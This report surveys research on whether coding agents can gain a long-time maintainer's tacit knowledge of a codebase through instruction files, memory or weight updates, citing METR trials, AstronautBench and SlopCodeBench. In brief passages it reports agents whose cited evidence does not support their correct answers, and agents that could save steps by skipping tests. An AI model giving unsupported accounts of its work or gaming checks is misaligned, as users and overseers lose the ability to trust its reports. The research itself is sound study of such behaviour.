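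Attempts that ran out of time counted as wrong, which makes seeing only the answer look less useful than it was. On the 23 problems that GPT-5.4 answered in every condition, it got 56.5% right with no teaching, 73.9% after seeing the answer and 95.7% after seeing the code. The transfer is also narrow, since an agent with working code may only have to change the inputs.

A second part of the test measures something closer to what a colleague learns over time. The agent reads a puzzling story and can ask up to 20 questions to work out what happened. In one story, a full solution must connect a failed rescue, an object that someone mistook for waterweed, and a fisherman's remark that no waterweed grows in the river. Knowing this solution won't help the agent with the next story, but a habit of asking early whether an important object is what it seems might help.

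Each agent worked through six stories with shrinking hints, read the solution after each one, and then attempted a seventh with no hint. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 37.1 out of 100 on the last story, compared with 24.5 when it attempted the same stories without the earlier six. For the other four models, the change ranged from −3.8 to +5.9 points and could have been chance. With seven stories, the test would usually not detect a gain of less than about 10 points. Qwen scored 86 when it could read the full set of example questions for a story, so whatever it learned replaced only a small part of that help.

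The third part has no comparison run without experience, but it shows how slowly an agent can correct itself. Agents ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year. In five runs, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro kept trying to buy or stock products that did not fit the machine's small slots. It eventually found a workable routine in three runs and went bankrupt in the other two. Kimi K2.6 started well but then waited more and restocked less, and its earnings fell from $5.89 a day in the first three months to $2.86 in the last three. The agents saw only the last eight events and the current state of the business, so a long-running agent that keeps proper notes might do better.

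### Answers that the agent's own evidence doesn't support

An agent can give more correct answers over time without having learned them from its work. *AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) checked for this in the video game Outer Wilds. The player explores a small solar system for about 22 minutes, until the sun explodes and everything resets except what the player knows. What the player learns in one place is often needed to get into another. For example, a player who has learned that jellyfish insulate against electricity can ride inside one through an electrical layer that otherwise blocks the way.

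After each of eight rounds, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol answered 164 questions about the game's world. For each answer, it had to cite when and where in its own recorded play it had found the evidence. Two AI judges then checked whether the answer was right and whether the recording supported it.

Correct answers rose from 24 to 44, or from 14.6% to 26.8% of the questions. One judge found support for 26 of the final 44 and the other for 30, so 41% or 32% of the correct answers had no support. Supported answers rose by 8 according to the first judge and by 11 according to the second, about half the increase in correct answers. Yu and Tian also compute a score that adds a point for each supported answer and subtracts one for each correct answer without support. On a scale from −100 to 100, it fell from 7.3 to 4.9 with the first judge and rose from 8.5 to 9.8 with the second.

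An answer can be unsupported for reasons other than guessing. The model may have known the game from its training data, or the agent may have seen the evidence and cited the wrong moment. The judges could also reject a recording that showed an object without naming it.

Of the 21 answers that became correct after the third round, 12 cited only evidence from earlier rounds. The agent may have learned more from evidence it had already seen, which would be a useful kind of learning. But the total number of correct answers also once fell from 40 to 38, so some answers switched between correct and incorrect by chance. The agent answered none of the ten questions about how to do something, such as getting past the electrical layer. These results come from one run. A second model, Gemini 4 Argon, rose from one correct answer to 13 or 14.

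### What a year on the job would add

In these tests, agents gained most from experience they could reuse almost unchanged, such as working code. They gained less, and less reliably, when they had to work out a general lesson and apply it to other tasks. This fits the earlier finding that agents make better use of records of success than of condensed lessons. The programmer could therefore keep a working script that resets and fills the test database, because an agent can adapt that script to the page-speed job more easily than it can apply a rule about migrations.

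All of the tests are short compared with a job. Claude Opus 5 spent an average of half an hour on each five-level task in the exam, and the eight rounds of Outer Wilds take about three hours of game time. *MetaClaw* (2026) describes a longer test, with 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays, but a day in its main part has only 10 to 15 questions. An employee gets to know a firm over hundreds of days, and an agent's notes over such a period would be far longer and more out of date than in these tests.

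The colleagues are also simulated or missing. In the chip task, a firmware lead asks a question on Slack, but the agent can't learn from her over lunch that the team distrusts a certain test, or notice that she always checks the counter readings first. The experts also fixed the five assignments and their checklists before the agent began. In a real team, the lead might read the first report and decide to buy a different processor core. Most of the agent's notes would then be useless, and it would have to work out which ones still applied.

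## What do experienced programmers know about a codebase that a coding assistant lacks?

After a few years on one codebase, a programmer knows a great deal about it that nobody has written down. Some of this tacit familiarity consists of plain facts. The programmer whose agent forgot to reset the test database might know these four:

| What she knows | What the agent sees | What the agent may do |
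|---|---|---|
| A strange line rounds prices twice because an old customer's invoices depend on it | A line that looks redundant | Delete it while tidying up |
| One test fails at random, and the team ignores it | A failing test | Rewrite code that already works |
| The main reviewer rejects any new outside library | Code that already uses several libraries | Add another |
| The team will replace the reporting module next month | A working module | Build a new feature on it |

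She could write each of these down in a sentence, but she mostly hasn't, because there are hundreds and she can't tell which one the next task will need.

Some knowledge is hard to pass on. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face among a million others but usually can't say how. Similarly, a programmer may see that a change is in the wrong place before she can explain why.

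In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers build up, which he called a theory. Someone who has the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify why it is written that way, and see how best to fit in a change. Naur thought that documents could never fully convey this understanding.

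His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it. The second group had the annotated code, written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the first group. In several major cases, the second group still proposed patches that ignored features the documentation discussed at length. The first group spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first group's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it ineffective.

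The second group had documentation covering the relevant features but failed to recognise where those features applied. Similarly, an agent can have the right note in its context and not use it.

Naur concluded that a program "dies" when the team that understands it breaks up, and that no new team can recover the theory from documents alone. His examples don't support so strong a claim, because the second group did finish a working compiler. He compared seeing how a new request resembles something the program already does to recognising a face, and argued that neither can be reduced to rules. But neural networks now learn to recognise faces from examples, without being given rules. Naur's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that written instructions are enough, but it doesn't show that a model could never acquire this kind of judgement.

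### How much familiarity helps people

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) compared people who knew a codebase with people who didn't. METR took real issues from its own data-analysis code and timed both the code's maintainers and outside contractors as they worked on them. Maintainers scored the solutions from 0 to 1, where 0.75 means acceptable with small flaws and 0.25 means the code needs changes before anyone can use it.

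| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16.2 | 1 |
| Correct the weights in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| Complete one part of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min (slightly different version) | 13.8 | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

METR reports that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Not all of this gap comes from familiarity with the code. Some contractors didn't know the tools and techniques, and asked questions such as "what is bootstrapping again?" Contractors also had to read the instructions and work out how to submit, which took between a quarter and three quarters of their time on other short tasks. But even if it took three quarters of the 81 minutes spent on the missing-file error, the remaining 20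 minutes would be four times what the maintainer needed. The ratio is only a rough guide because it is based on four comparisons from one codebase.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted the same issues. None added the comments in about 30 attempts, although this was one of the easiest jobs for a maintainer. Overall, the contractors' times predicted the models' success better than the maintainers' times did. The models could handle the tools that had puzzled the contractors, but they did poorly with the larger context of a real codebase. All three models are now long out of date.

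New employees take time to close this gap. *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, by Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, studied developers in eight Microsoft product groups, using software releases from 2009 to early 2014. It counted new hires as fully productive once they matched the average output of existing staff, measured by code submissions, lines changed and files changed. This often took weeks or months, though the paper omits the exact times for confidentiality.

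The researchers also surveyed 411 developers who had been at the company for 6 to 13 months. About two thirds said poor documentation had delayed their first contribution. Having a mentor and asking questions helped, which fits Naur's view that newcomers need to work alongside people who already understand the program.

A developer's output may also level off before they have finished learning. The number of tasks a developer completed each month stopped rising within a few months on some small and medium projects, and within a year on one large project. Adjusted for task difficulty, output was still rising after three years.

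### The 2025 trial with experienced developers

If familiarity with a codebase matters this much, an AI assistant that lacks it might be of little use to a developer who has it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

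Each developer listed real bugs and feature requests to work on, and estimated how long each would take. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Over 246 tasks, allowing AI increased the time per task by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed the data and found that 19% is the average proportional change for a task, while total hours rose by 24%. Its confidence interval for the 19% increase runs from just below zero to about 42%, so the evidence for a slowdown is a little weaker than it first appeared.

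Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. One was that the AI lacked undocumented knowledge of the codebase. A developer said that the AI behaved like a new contributor and didn't pick the right place to make edits. Another said that one line had to stay because of a "weird case of backwards compatibility", and that it was very hard to give the model that kind of context.

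The developers' own expertise was a second likely cause of the slowdown. AI slowed them down more on familiar types of task and on tasks they could complete from memory. It was more useful where they lacked knowledge. One developer estimated that it saved three hours on a first attempt at using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes). Another learned from Cursor about a helper function in the project's own tests.

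The trial can't show whether the AI did poor work because it lacked the developers' knowledge, or whether the developers were so fast alone that even a good assistant had little to add. Becker and colleagues describe their evidence on causes as speculative. Having the same developers also work on unfamiliar codebases would help separate the two explanations, because the AI would lack local knowledge of all the codebases, while the developers would have it only for the familiar ones.

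### Why the follow-up could not settle the question

The 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones completed over 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated in February that AI had reduced the time per task by 18% for returning developers (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

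METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI and because the pay had fallen to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which AI was not allowed. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

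If the returning developers really did speed up, it was probably because the models had improved or the developers had learned to use them better, since nothing suggests that the AI had become familiar with their projects. The new group worked on more varied projects, including smaller and newer ones, where unwritten history should matter less and AI should help more, but their estimated gain was smaller. With intervals this wide and so much selection, the difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that unfamiliarity with the projects had held the AI back.

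### Code that passes the tests but fails review

A trial that measures time doesn't show whether a project would accept code that an agent wrote on its own. In March, METR (2026) reported that four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three established open-source projects, had reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades code with automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

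The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged into their main code, and accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

The reasons for rejection differ in how much they have to do with local knowledge:

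- Code quality. This includes ignoring the project's standards, the clearest sign of missing local knowledge, but also code that is just verbose or clumsy.
- Breaking other code. An experienced maintainer might have known what depended on the part that the agent changed, though careful searching or testing could also have revealed it.
- Not solving the problem. This is often an ordinary programming error, but sometimes the issue leaves out something that insiders take for granted.

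METR counts departures from project standards together with other quality problems, so we can't tell from its results how many rejections local knowledge would have prevented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, although neither model had previously worked on these projects as an employee would. So general skill accounts for some of what reviewers look for. The agents also had only one attempt, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the remaining problems.

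OpenAI points out that people wrote these issues for one another, often during long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the description, the accepted code and the tests don't always match. An agent that receives only the description may fail because a crucial detail came up in a discussion it wasn't given.

The maintainers also rejected nearly a third of the human patches, even though their projects had already accepted that code. What a reviewer rejects must therefore depend partly on the reviewer and the circumstances. A new colleague would have to learn the habits of particular people and keep up as those people change their minds.

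### Karpathy's unconventional code

Coding agents may have particular trouble with a codebase that departs from common practice. Karpathy tried Claude Code and Codex while building nanochat in autumn 2025 and called them "net unhelpful", as Willison records. He complained that the models kept trying to use the standard component for coordinating GPUs. He told Patel that they also added error handling everywhere, as if nanochat were a commercial product, and used outdated functions.

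The excess error handling suggests that the model lacked tacit knowledge. Karpathy had made assumptions and was content to leave some failures unhandled, but a model can't easily tell from the code whether a missing check is deliberate.

He preferred autocomplete. He went to the right place in the file, typed a few letters and let the model finish, so he supplied the knowledge of where a change belonged. The developers in METR's trial had also found that AI lacked this knowledge. Agents did help him rewrite one component in Rust, a programming language he was fairly new to. He had a Python version he fully understood and tests to check the result.

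By March 2026, an agent was improving nanochat by itself. It ran about 700 experiments in two days and found about 20 changes that made a small model train faster. These changes also cut a larger model's training time by 11% (Kahn 2026, *The Karpathy Loop*), from 2.02 to 1.80 hours according to the newsletter Latent Space.

The agent could do this without knowing why Karpathy had written each line. It worked on only 630 lines of code and had one clear measure of success, so it could change something, train a model and see whether the result improved. But if no one has written a test for the old customer's invoices, an agent could delete the programmer's double-rounding line, pass every test and learn of the mistake only when the customer complained.

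### How far an agent can get without local experience

This gap arguably matters less than it used to. An agent can read a codebase the size of nanochat all at once. Even in 2025, Karpathy sometimes pasted the entire project into GPT-5 Pro and found the answers surprisingly good. The projects in METR's first trial are too large for that. At ten tokens a line, 1.1 million lines come to 11 million tokens, about 11 times the context limit of recent Claude models. But an agent can search the code and its history, and may find a function in minutes that a new employee would take weeks to come across. If rereading is that quick, forgetting the code between sessions matters much less for an agent than it would for a person.

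Agents also complete long tasks in code they have never seen. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the current set of 228 software tasks. Some models now have a horizon beyond 16 hours, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) excludes models above that length from its estimate of the trend.

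However, METR chose tasks that need little background. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the tasks are clearly scoped and automatically scored, and that METR says they differ from real work in these respects. They average 3.2 on a 16-point scale of messiness, and none scores above 8. The time estimates for the longest tasks are also the least certain, because METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that it estimates at eight hours or more. A long horizon is strong evidence of general ability, but it can't show that agents do as well when the work depends on local knowledge.

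In the 2025 results, each extra point of messiness lowered models' success rate by about 8 percentage points, after accounting for task length. But models were improving about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones.

The human times in these tests also come largely from people new to the code. If a maintainer is 5 to 18 times as fast, a task that takes an outsider 16 hours would take the maintainer about 50 minutes to 3 hours. That probably exaggerates the difference on long tasks, because an outsider has to get oriented only once. Still, a task counted as "a day's work" may take someone who knows the codebase considerably less than a day.

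In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, Edward Yang predicted in January 2026 that the trend in task length would eventually break, when good work requires more context than a harness can supply on the fly. A senior engineer hired to lead a large project first reads code and documents, talks to people, shadows colleagues handling live faults, and takes on small starter tasks.

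Yang considers three ways for a model to acquire the same context. Someone could write it all into the prompt, but would have to do so again for every project. The model could have instructions for finding what it needs, though it might have to interview people. Or it could build up experience on the job through continual learning, but it would often be as slow as a person, because nobody can learn from a feature's release until it happens. METR's tasks need so little of this context that the longer horizons reached since January don't refute him.

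Yang also points out that users don't expect an assistant to behave like a senior engineer. Many would be surprised if a coding agent asked about other teams or the company's priorities for the next six months. But if nobody has written down the team's plans, the programmer's agent can only find out that the reporting module will be gone in a month by asking.

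## Can instruction files or repeated work on one codebase supply that knowledge?

Researchers have tested both instruction files, in which a team writes down some of its knowledge, and repeated work on issues from the same codebase, from which an agent might pick up the rest. So far, neither reliably gives an agent the familiarity of an experienced maintainer.

Suppose the programmer asks her agent to fix a wrong total on an invoice. The agent starts with the instruction file in its context. It searches the repository, the folder that holds the project's code and its history, for the function that computes totals. It then opens several files, runs the tests and makes a change. When she reports a refund bug the next day, a new session begins with many of the same searches. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) examined 60 tasks and found that after an agent had worked on at least five earlier tasks in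 the same repository, about 30% of its actions repeated earlier ones.

The agent can recover much of this knowledge by searching. It can see which other functions use the total and learn how the tests work from a failed run. It can also read the version history, where developers attach a short message to each change. If someone explained there that an old customer's invoices need prices rounded twice, the agent can learn why the strange line exists. But it has to think to look there, and the message may only say "fix rounding" without giving the reason.

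Other decisions leave no trace in the repository. If the team tried storing prices in a cache for two days, found that customers saw old prices, and threw the work away, nothing in the code shows that anyone considered a cache, so an agent may well propose one.

### Tests with and without an instruction file

Over 60,000 open-source repositories contain an instruction file for agents, often called AGENTS.md. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They collected 138 issues from 12 little-known Python projects whose developers had written such a file, with an average length of 641 words. Four agents attempted each issue once with no file, once with a file that a model had generated from the repository, and once with the developers' own file. The table gives the share of issues solved and the average cost per issue:

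| Model | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% ($1.15) | 65.2% ($1.33) | 70.3% ($1.30) |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% ($0.38) | 68.1% ($0.57) | 68.1% ($0.54) |
| GPT-5.1 Mini | 54.3% ($0.18) | 50.7% ($0.20) | 55.8% ($0.19) |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% ($0.13) | 47.1% ($0.15) | 53.6% ($0.15) |

On average, the developers' files raised success by 2.4 percentage points and the model-written files lowered it by about 2. Either change could easily be due to chance, but the roughly 4-point gap between the two kinds of file is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.038). On 300 issues from well-known projects, model-written files lowered success by half a percentage point. The effect on cost is much clearer. Model-written files raised cost by 20% on the well-known projects and 23% on the others, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%.

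The files changed what the agents did. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per issue when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With an instruction file, they also ran more tests, searched more and read more files. This helps explain how extra instructions can hurt. A rule such as "run the full test suite before finishing" makes sense for a large change, but it wastes time and context on a one-line fix. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the advice on testing from the model-written files, GPT-5.2's cost per issue fell from $0.47 to $0.37, with no significant change in success.

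Codebase overviews, which model providers recommend, did not help the agents reach the relevant files sooner. In *TokenEconomizer*, a structural map of the repository lowered costs on the projects Django and Sphinx but raised them on SymPy.

The likely reason is that a model-written file mostly repeats what the agent could find anyway. Gloaguen and colleagues checked this by deleting all the other documentation from the repositories. The model-written files then raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. So a file can help when the repository has no other documentation, but a model that writes one from the repository can't include what only the developers know.

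The experiment probably understates how much a good instruction file helps a team. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite every issue as a detailed specification, because many of the originals were too vague to test. When they did the same to the well-known issues, success rose by about 15 points, so the rewriting supplied a lot of missing context and left less for an instruction file to add. They also scored only whether tests passed, so a file got no credit for stopping an agent from adding a library the reviewer would reject.

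Some evidence favors context files. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which they made Codex agents faster and cheaper, though that study did not control for how the agents received the text.

Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that instruction files include only requirements the agent can't find elsewhere. The four facts from the programmer's codebase fit that advice well and would take perhaps a hundred words. But she still has to remember to write them down, and someone has to delete the note about the reporting module after the team replaces it.

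### Nineteen issues in two libraries

An agent might also learn such things by working. The codebase task in Continual Learning Bench tests this with 19 real bugs. The first nine are from tablib, a Python library for handling tables, and the next ten are from tenacity, a library for retrying failed operations. The bugs in each library come from a period of at most a year and often involve the same files, test commands and conventions for writing a fix. By the fourth tablib bug, an agent that remembers its work should know that most of the logic is in core.py and how to run the matching tests.

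The agent has 40 steps per issue. If its fix passes hidden tests, its score is

1 − (steps used − 1)/40,

and otherwise it is zero. An agent that solves an issue in nine steps scores 0.80. If familiarity saves it four of those steps, it scores 0.90. Solving an issue it would otherwise have failed is worth about eight times as much as that saving, so the score depends far more on whether the agent can fix the bug than on how well it knows its way around.

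Asawa and colleagues describe the gain of their top-ranked system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, as minimal on this task. Their totals suggest a larger gain, since the system scored 9.8 out of 19 with its experience and 7.1 without it. The system could have saved nearly six steps on every issue or solved three or four more issues, but the published score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

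Results for the other systems were mostly weaker. Four of the 12 did worse with experience than without it. GPT-5.4 with Mem0 had the largest gain, 3.0 points, partly because it scored only 8.1 without memory, while GPT-5.4 scored up to 10.0 without memory in other harnesses.

The agent may also have little to learn from the task. Both libraries are small and public, and in Asawa and colleagues' example, the agent finds the right function with a single search command. Remembering the location would save it one or two steps out of 40. In a codebase of a million lines with several similarly named functions, it might save many more.

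### Longer series of real issues

*SWE-Bench-CL* (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025) arranges 273 issues from eight Python projects into longer series, with up to 50 issues per project. It orders each project's issues by date and then by difficulty, with the easier ones first. The planned comparison tests whether an agent solves more of the later issues when it is given summaries of its earlier attempts.

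The first results are not usable because the testing software did not fit the new series and often failed, so the agents' memory probably filled up with failed attempts. Success rates stayed below about 8.5%, and agents with memory did the same as or slightly worse than those without it.

The analysis of the issues themselves is more informative. On average, two fixes shared only 11% of their distinct words and symbols, so an agent could rarely reuse an old fix directly. The share of issues that touched the same files as others ranged from 13% in scikit-learn to 59% in xarray. An agent could still learn from past issues, since two very different fixes may need the same test command or have to satisfy the same reviewer. But with so little overlap, showing an agent the most similar past fix usually won't be enough. It may even be harmful, since adding an unrelated issue and its fix to the prompt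 changed models' answers considerably.

Joshi and colleagues list several limits. The series cover only open-source Python projects, fix times are a rough guide to difficulty, and two issues can depend on each other without touching the same file. Real teams also work on several things at once, interrupt that work for urgent repairs and review each other's changes, and a sorted list of issues does not reproduce any of this.

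### Agents that extend their own code

In both of these tests, every issue starts from code that the project's developers wrote, so the agent never has to work with its own earlier decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 36 programs from scratch and then extend them in stages, with 196 stages in all. One program searches source code. It starts with text patterns in Python files, and later stages add, in order, two more languages, patterns based on the structure of the code, automatic corrections, and three further languages. An agent that writes the rules for Python directly into its main function will have to rewrite much of that function later.

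At each stage, the agent receives the new requirements and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation. It therefore has to work out the design of its own program from the code alone.

No agent passed every test at every stage of any program. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all tests at 14.8% of the stages. Here too, unrepaired faults count against every later stage. But the average pass rate on just the main features of the current stage also fell, from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, while the cost per stage more than doubled.

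Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code itself changed. Their measure of erosion gives each function a mass,

mass = complexity × √(lines of code),

where complexity counts the independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten small ones with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 50%. If the agent puts the next feature into the large function, which grows to a complexity of 30 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 64%.

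Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. In one program, the main function Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, as the agent added nearly identical branches for seven options instead of writing one shared helper. Erosion also rose in 53% of 473 human-run Python projects, where it averaged 0.34, compared with 0.68 in the agents' code. The rates are harder to compare than the averages, because each stage adds a substantial feature to a young program, whereas a commit in an established project may change only a few lines.

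A prompt listing bad habits to avoid lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but most models' code still got worse from stage to stage. GPT-5.5 also passed fewer stages with the prompt, 9.2% instead of 14.8%.

These runs don't show whether memory would help, since the agents had none. An agent with notes on why it chose a design might extend that design more carefully, and Orlanski and colleagues could test this. The models they tested are also no longer the best. In October 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page listed nothing newer than GPT-5.5.

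### Better results from late 2026

Researchers have since found some benefits from experience with a repository. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) gave agents earlier tasks from the same project whose relevance to the new task was known. Memory helped the agents find the exact place to edit and produce more correct fixes. Full records of past work saved far more steps than the condensed notes of memory systems, because the notes tended to leave out how the agent had done the work. Failures occurred mainly when agents reused a memory without checking whether it still applied.

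*CoReMem* (2026) lets the repository change from task to task, as it would in a real job. It reports that existing memory methods did not reliably save steps or tokens on later tasks, though one version of its own method came close to cutting both. The most valuable memories pointed to a particular place in the code or to a check that the agent could run. For the programmer, "run this script to confirm that old invoices still match" would probably be a more useful memory than a paragraph about rounding.

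Notes can also lead an agent to explore less of the codebase. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), agents that received a short description of the code they had written earlier opened 13.5 files per turn, compared with 27.7 without it. They reused their own code more, though this rate fell from 82.9% to 58.9% over the series. But they found only 35.1% of the useful code already in the repository, compared with 55.5% without the notes. An agent that knows its own code well may therefore be more likely to duplicate something a colleague has already built.

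Other researchers have tried to teach agents the reviewers' preferences. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Learning to Commit, in which an agent attempts old issues, compares its changes with the developers' own, and turns the differences into guidance. An agent that kept adding libraries where the developers had not could work out the main reviewer's rule without being told. The test rightly used later changes to the same project, but it centred on one repository. Another system uses review comments that the team has accepted to write standing instructions and a checklist.

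### How to tell whether an agent knows a codebase better

None of these tests follows an agent through weeks of work with one team. A test that did would need stateful and stateless runs on the same new issues, plus a control run with experience of a different project.

An agent that has become familiar with a codebase should take fewer steps, especially before it opens the right file. But an agent can also save steps by skipping tests or, as with the notes on earlier code, by not looking around. A test of familiarity should therefore also check whether reviewers raise fewer objections to the agent's changes when they don't know which run produced them. METR's maintainers reviewed patches in this way, but the patches came from agents with no history on the projects.

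The agent should also stop repeating errors that someone has corrected. To measure this, researchers would have to count repeated errors only on tasks where the error could happen again. Suppose a reviewer tells the agent not to add outside libraries, and five of the next 20 issues have an obvious solution that uses one. If the agent adds a library in four of those five issues when it works without its earlier experience, but in only one when it has that experience, the correction has mostly lasted. The overall success rate for the 20 issues could fail to show this, since code with the extra library might pass every test.

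## Why do providers not update a model's weights from each user's corrections?

If a correction changed the agent's weights, the programmer would not have to write it down and the agent would not have to look it up later. Training a model on her rule about resetting the test database is easy, but it is much harder to change only the behaviour she had in mind, and to do this separately for a very large number of customers.

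### How new training overwrites old

A model with only two weights is enough to show catastrophic forgetting. Suppose it decides whether to reset a database before a migration by computing

score = *w*₁ × *m* + *w*₂ × *l*,

where *m* is 1 for any migration and *l* is 1 if the database is the live one. It resets the database if the score is above one half. Both weights start at 0, so the model already handles its first task correctly, which is to leave the live database alone. The programmer's correction adds a second task. For a migration on the test database, the score should be 1.

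Training works through gradient steps, small changes to the weights in the direction that reduces the error. If the error is ½(target − score)², each step changes a weight by

η × (target − score) × the input that the weight multiplies,

where η is the step size. On the test database, *m* is 1 and *l* is 0, so the steps change *w*₁ and leave *w*₂ at 0. With η = 0.5, *w*₁ rises to 0.5, then 0.75, and reaches about 0.97 after five steps. The model now resets the test database. But migrations on the live database also use *w*₁, so their score has risen to 0.97 too, and the model would delete the customers' data.

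The model could have learned both lessons. With *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = −1, the score is 1 for the test database and 0 for the live one, and alternating between the two kinds of migration during training would produce these weights. The damage came from training on the new task alone. In this model, a training step on one task changes the score on another in proportion to the overlap between their inputs, and a language model uses many of the same weights for almost everything it does.

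Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, measured how much a model with 1.3 billion weights forgot when it learned new facts. They trained it on 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and then tested it on a separate set of questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when training changed all the weights, and by 71% when training changed only an adapter, a small set of added weights.

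The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. Developers can do this when they prepare a new model version. Lin and colleagues point out that replay becomes less practical as experience accumulates, because there is more to rehearse. Current models also go through many rounds of training, and the model learns something worth preserving in each. Rehearsing all of it for every correction from every customer would cost far more than most corrections are worth.

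### What one correction leaves out

A correction often doesn't identify which behaviour needs to change. If a programmer ends a three-hour session with "that was a mess", she may mean a failed command, a missing test or a confusing explanation. Automatic scores have this problem too. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a May 2026 post by the code editor company Cursor, describes an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The one bad call barely affects the score for the whole session, so training on that score does little to discourage it.

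The programmer's rule is clearer than that, but it could still cover one database, all her team's test databases or every test database in the world. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model judge whether complaints and corrections from real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It judged that only 47.9% of them should. In one example of feedback that shouldn't, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the model's judgements in a sample, so a shared model would be wrong to learn roughly half of such feedback literally.

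Each correction also provides very little training data. Lin and colleagues note that repeated training on a single message is especially likely to damage a model's general abilities. They used a batch of 64 paraphrases to teach their model one fact. Paraphrases help a model recognise a rule in different words, but they don't show it when the rule doesn't apply. In the two-weight example, the model needed an example of a migration on the live database, which the programmer never mentioned. Another model could invent such examples, but it would have to guess which exceptions she would want.

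### Learning from logged conversations

A provider with millions of users might hope that these gaps average out. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether feedback in ordinary conversations could improve a model, using two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

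They then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. One method raised the probability of responses that users had praised and lowered the probability of those they had complained about. The other methods trained the models on answers from a better model, GPT-4o mini, which was either given the user's complaint or not. The table gives the results with WildChat data on two tests, MT-Bench and WildBench. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written for the test, while WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users.

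| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised responses up, criticised ones down | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Better model's answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Better model's answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

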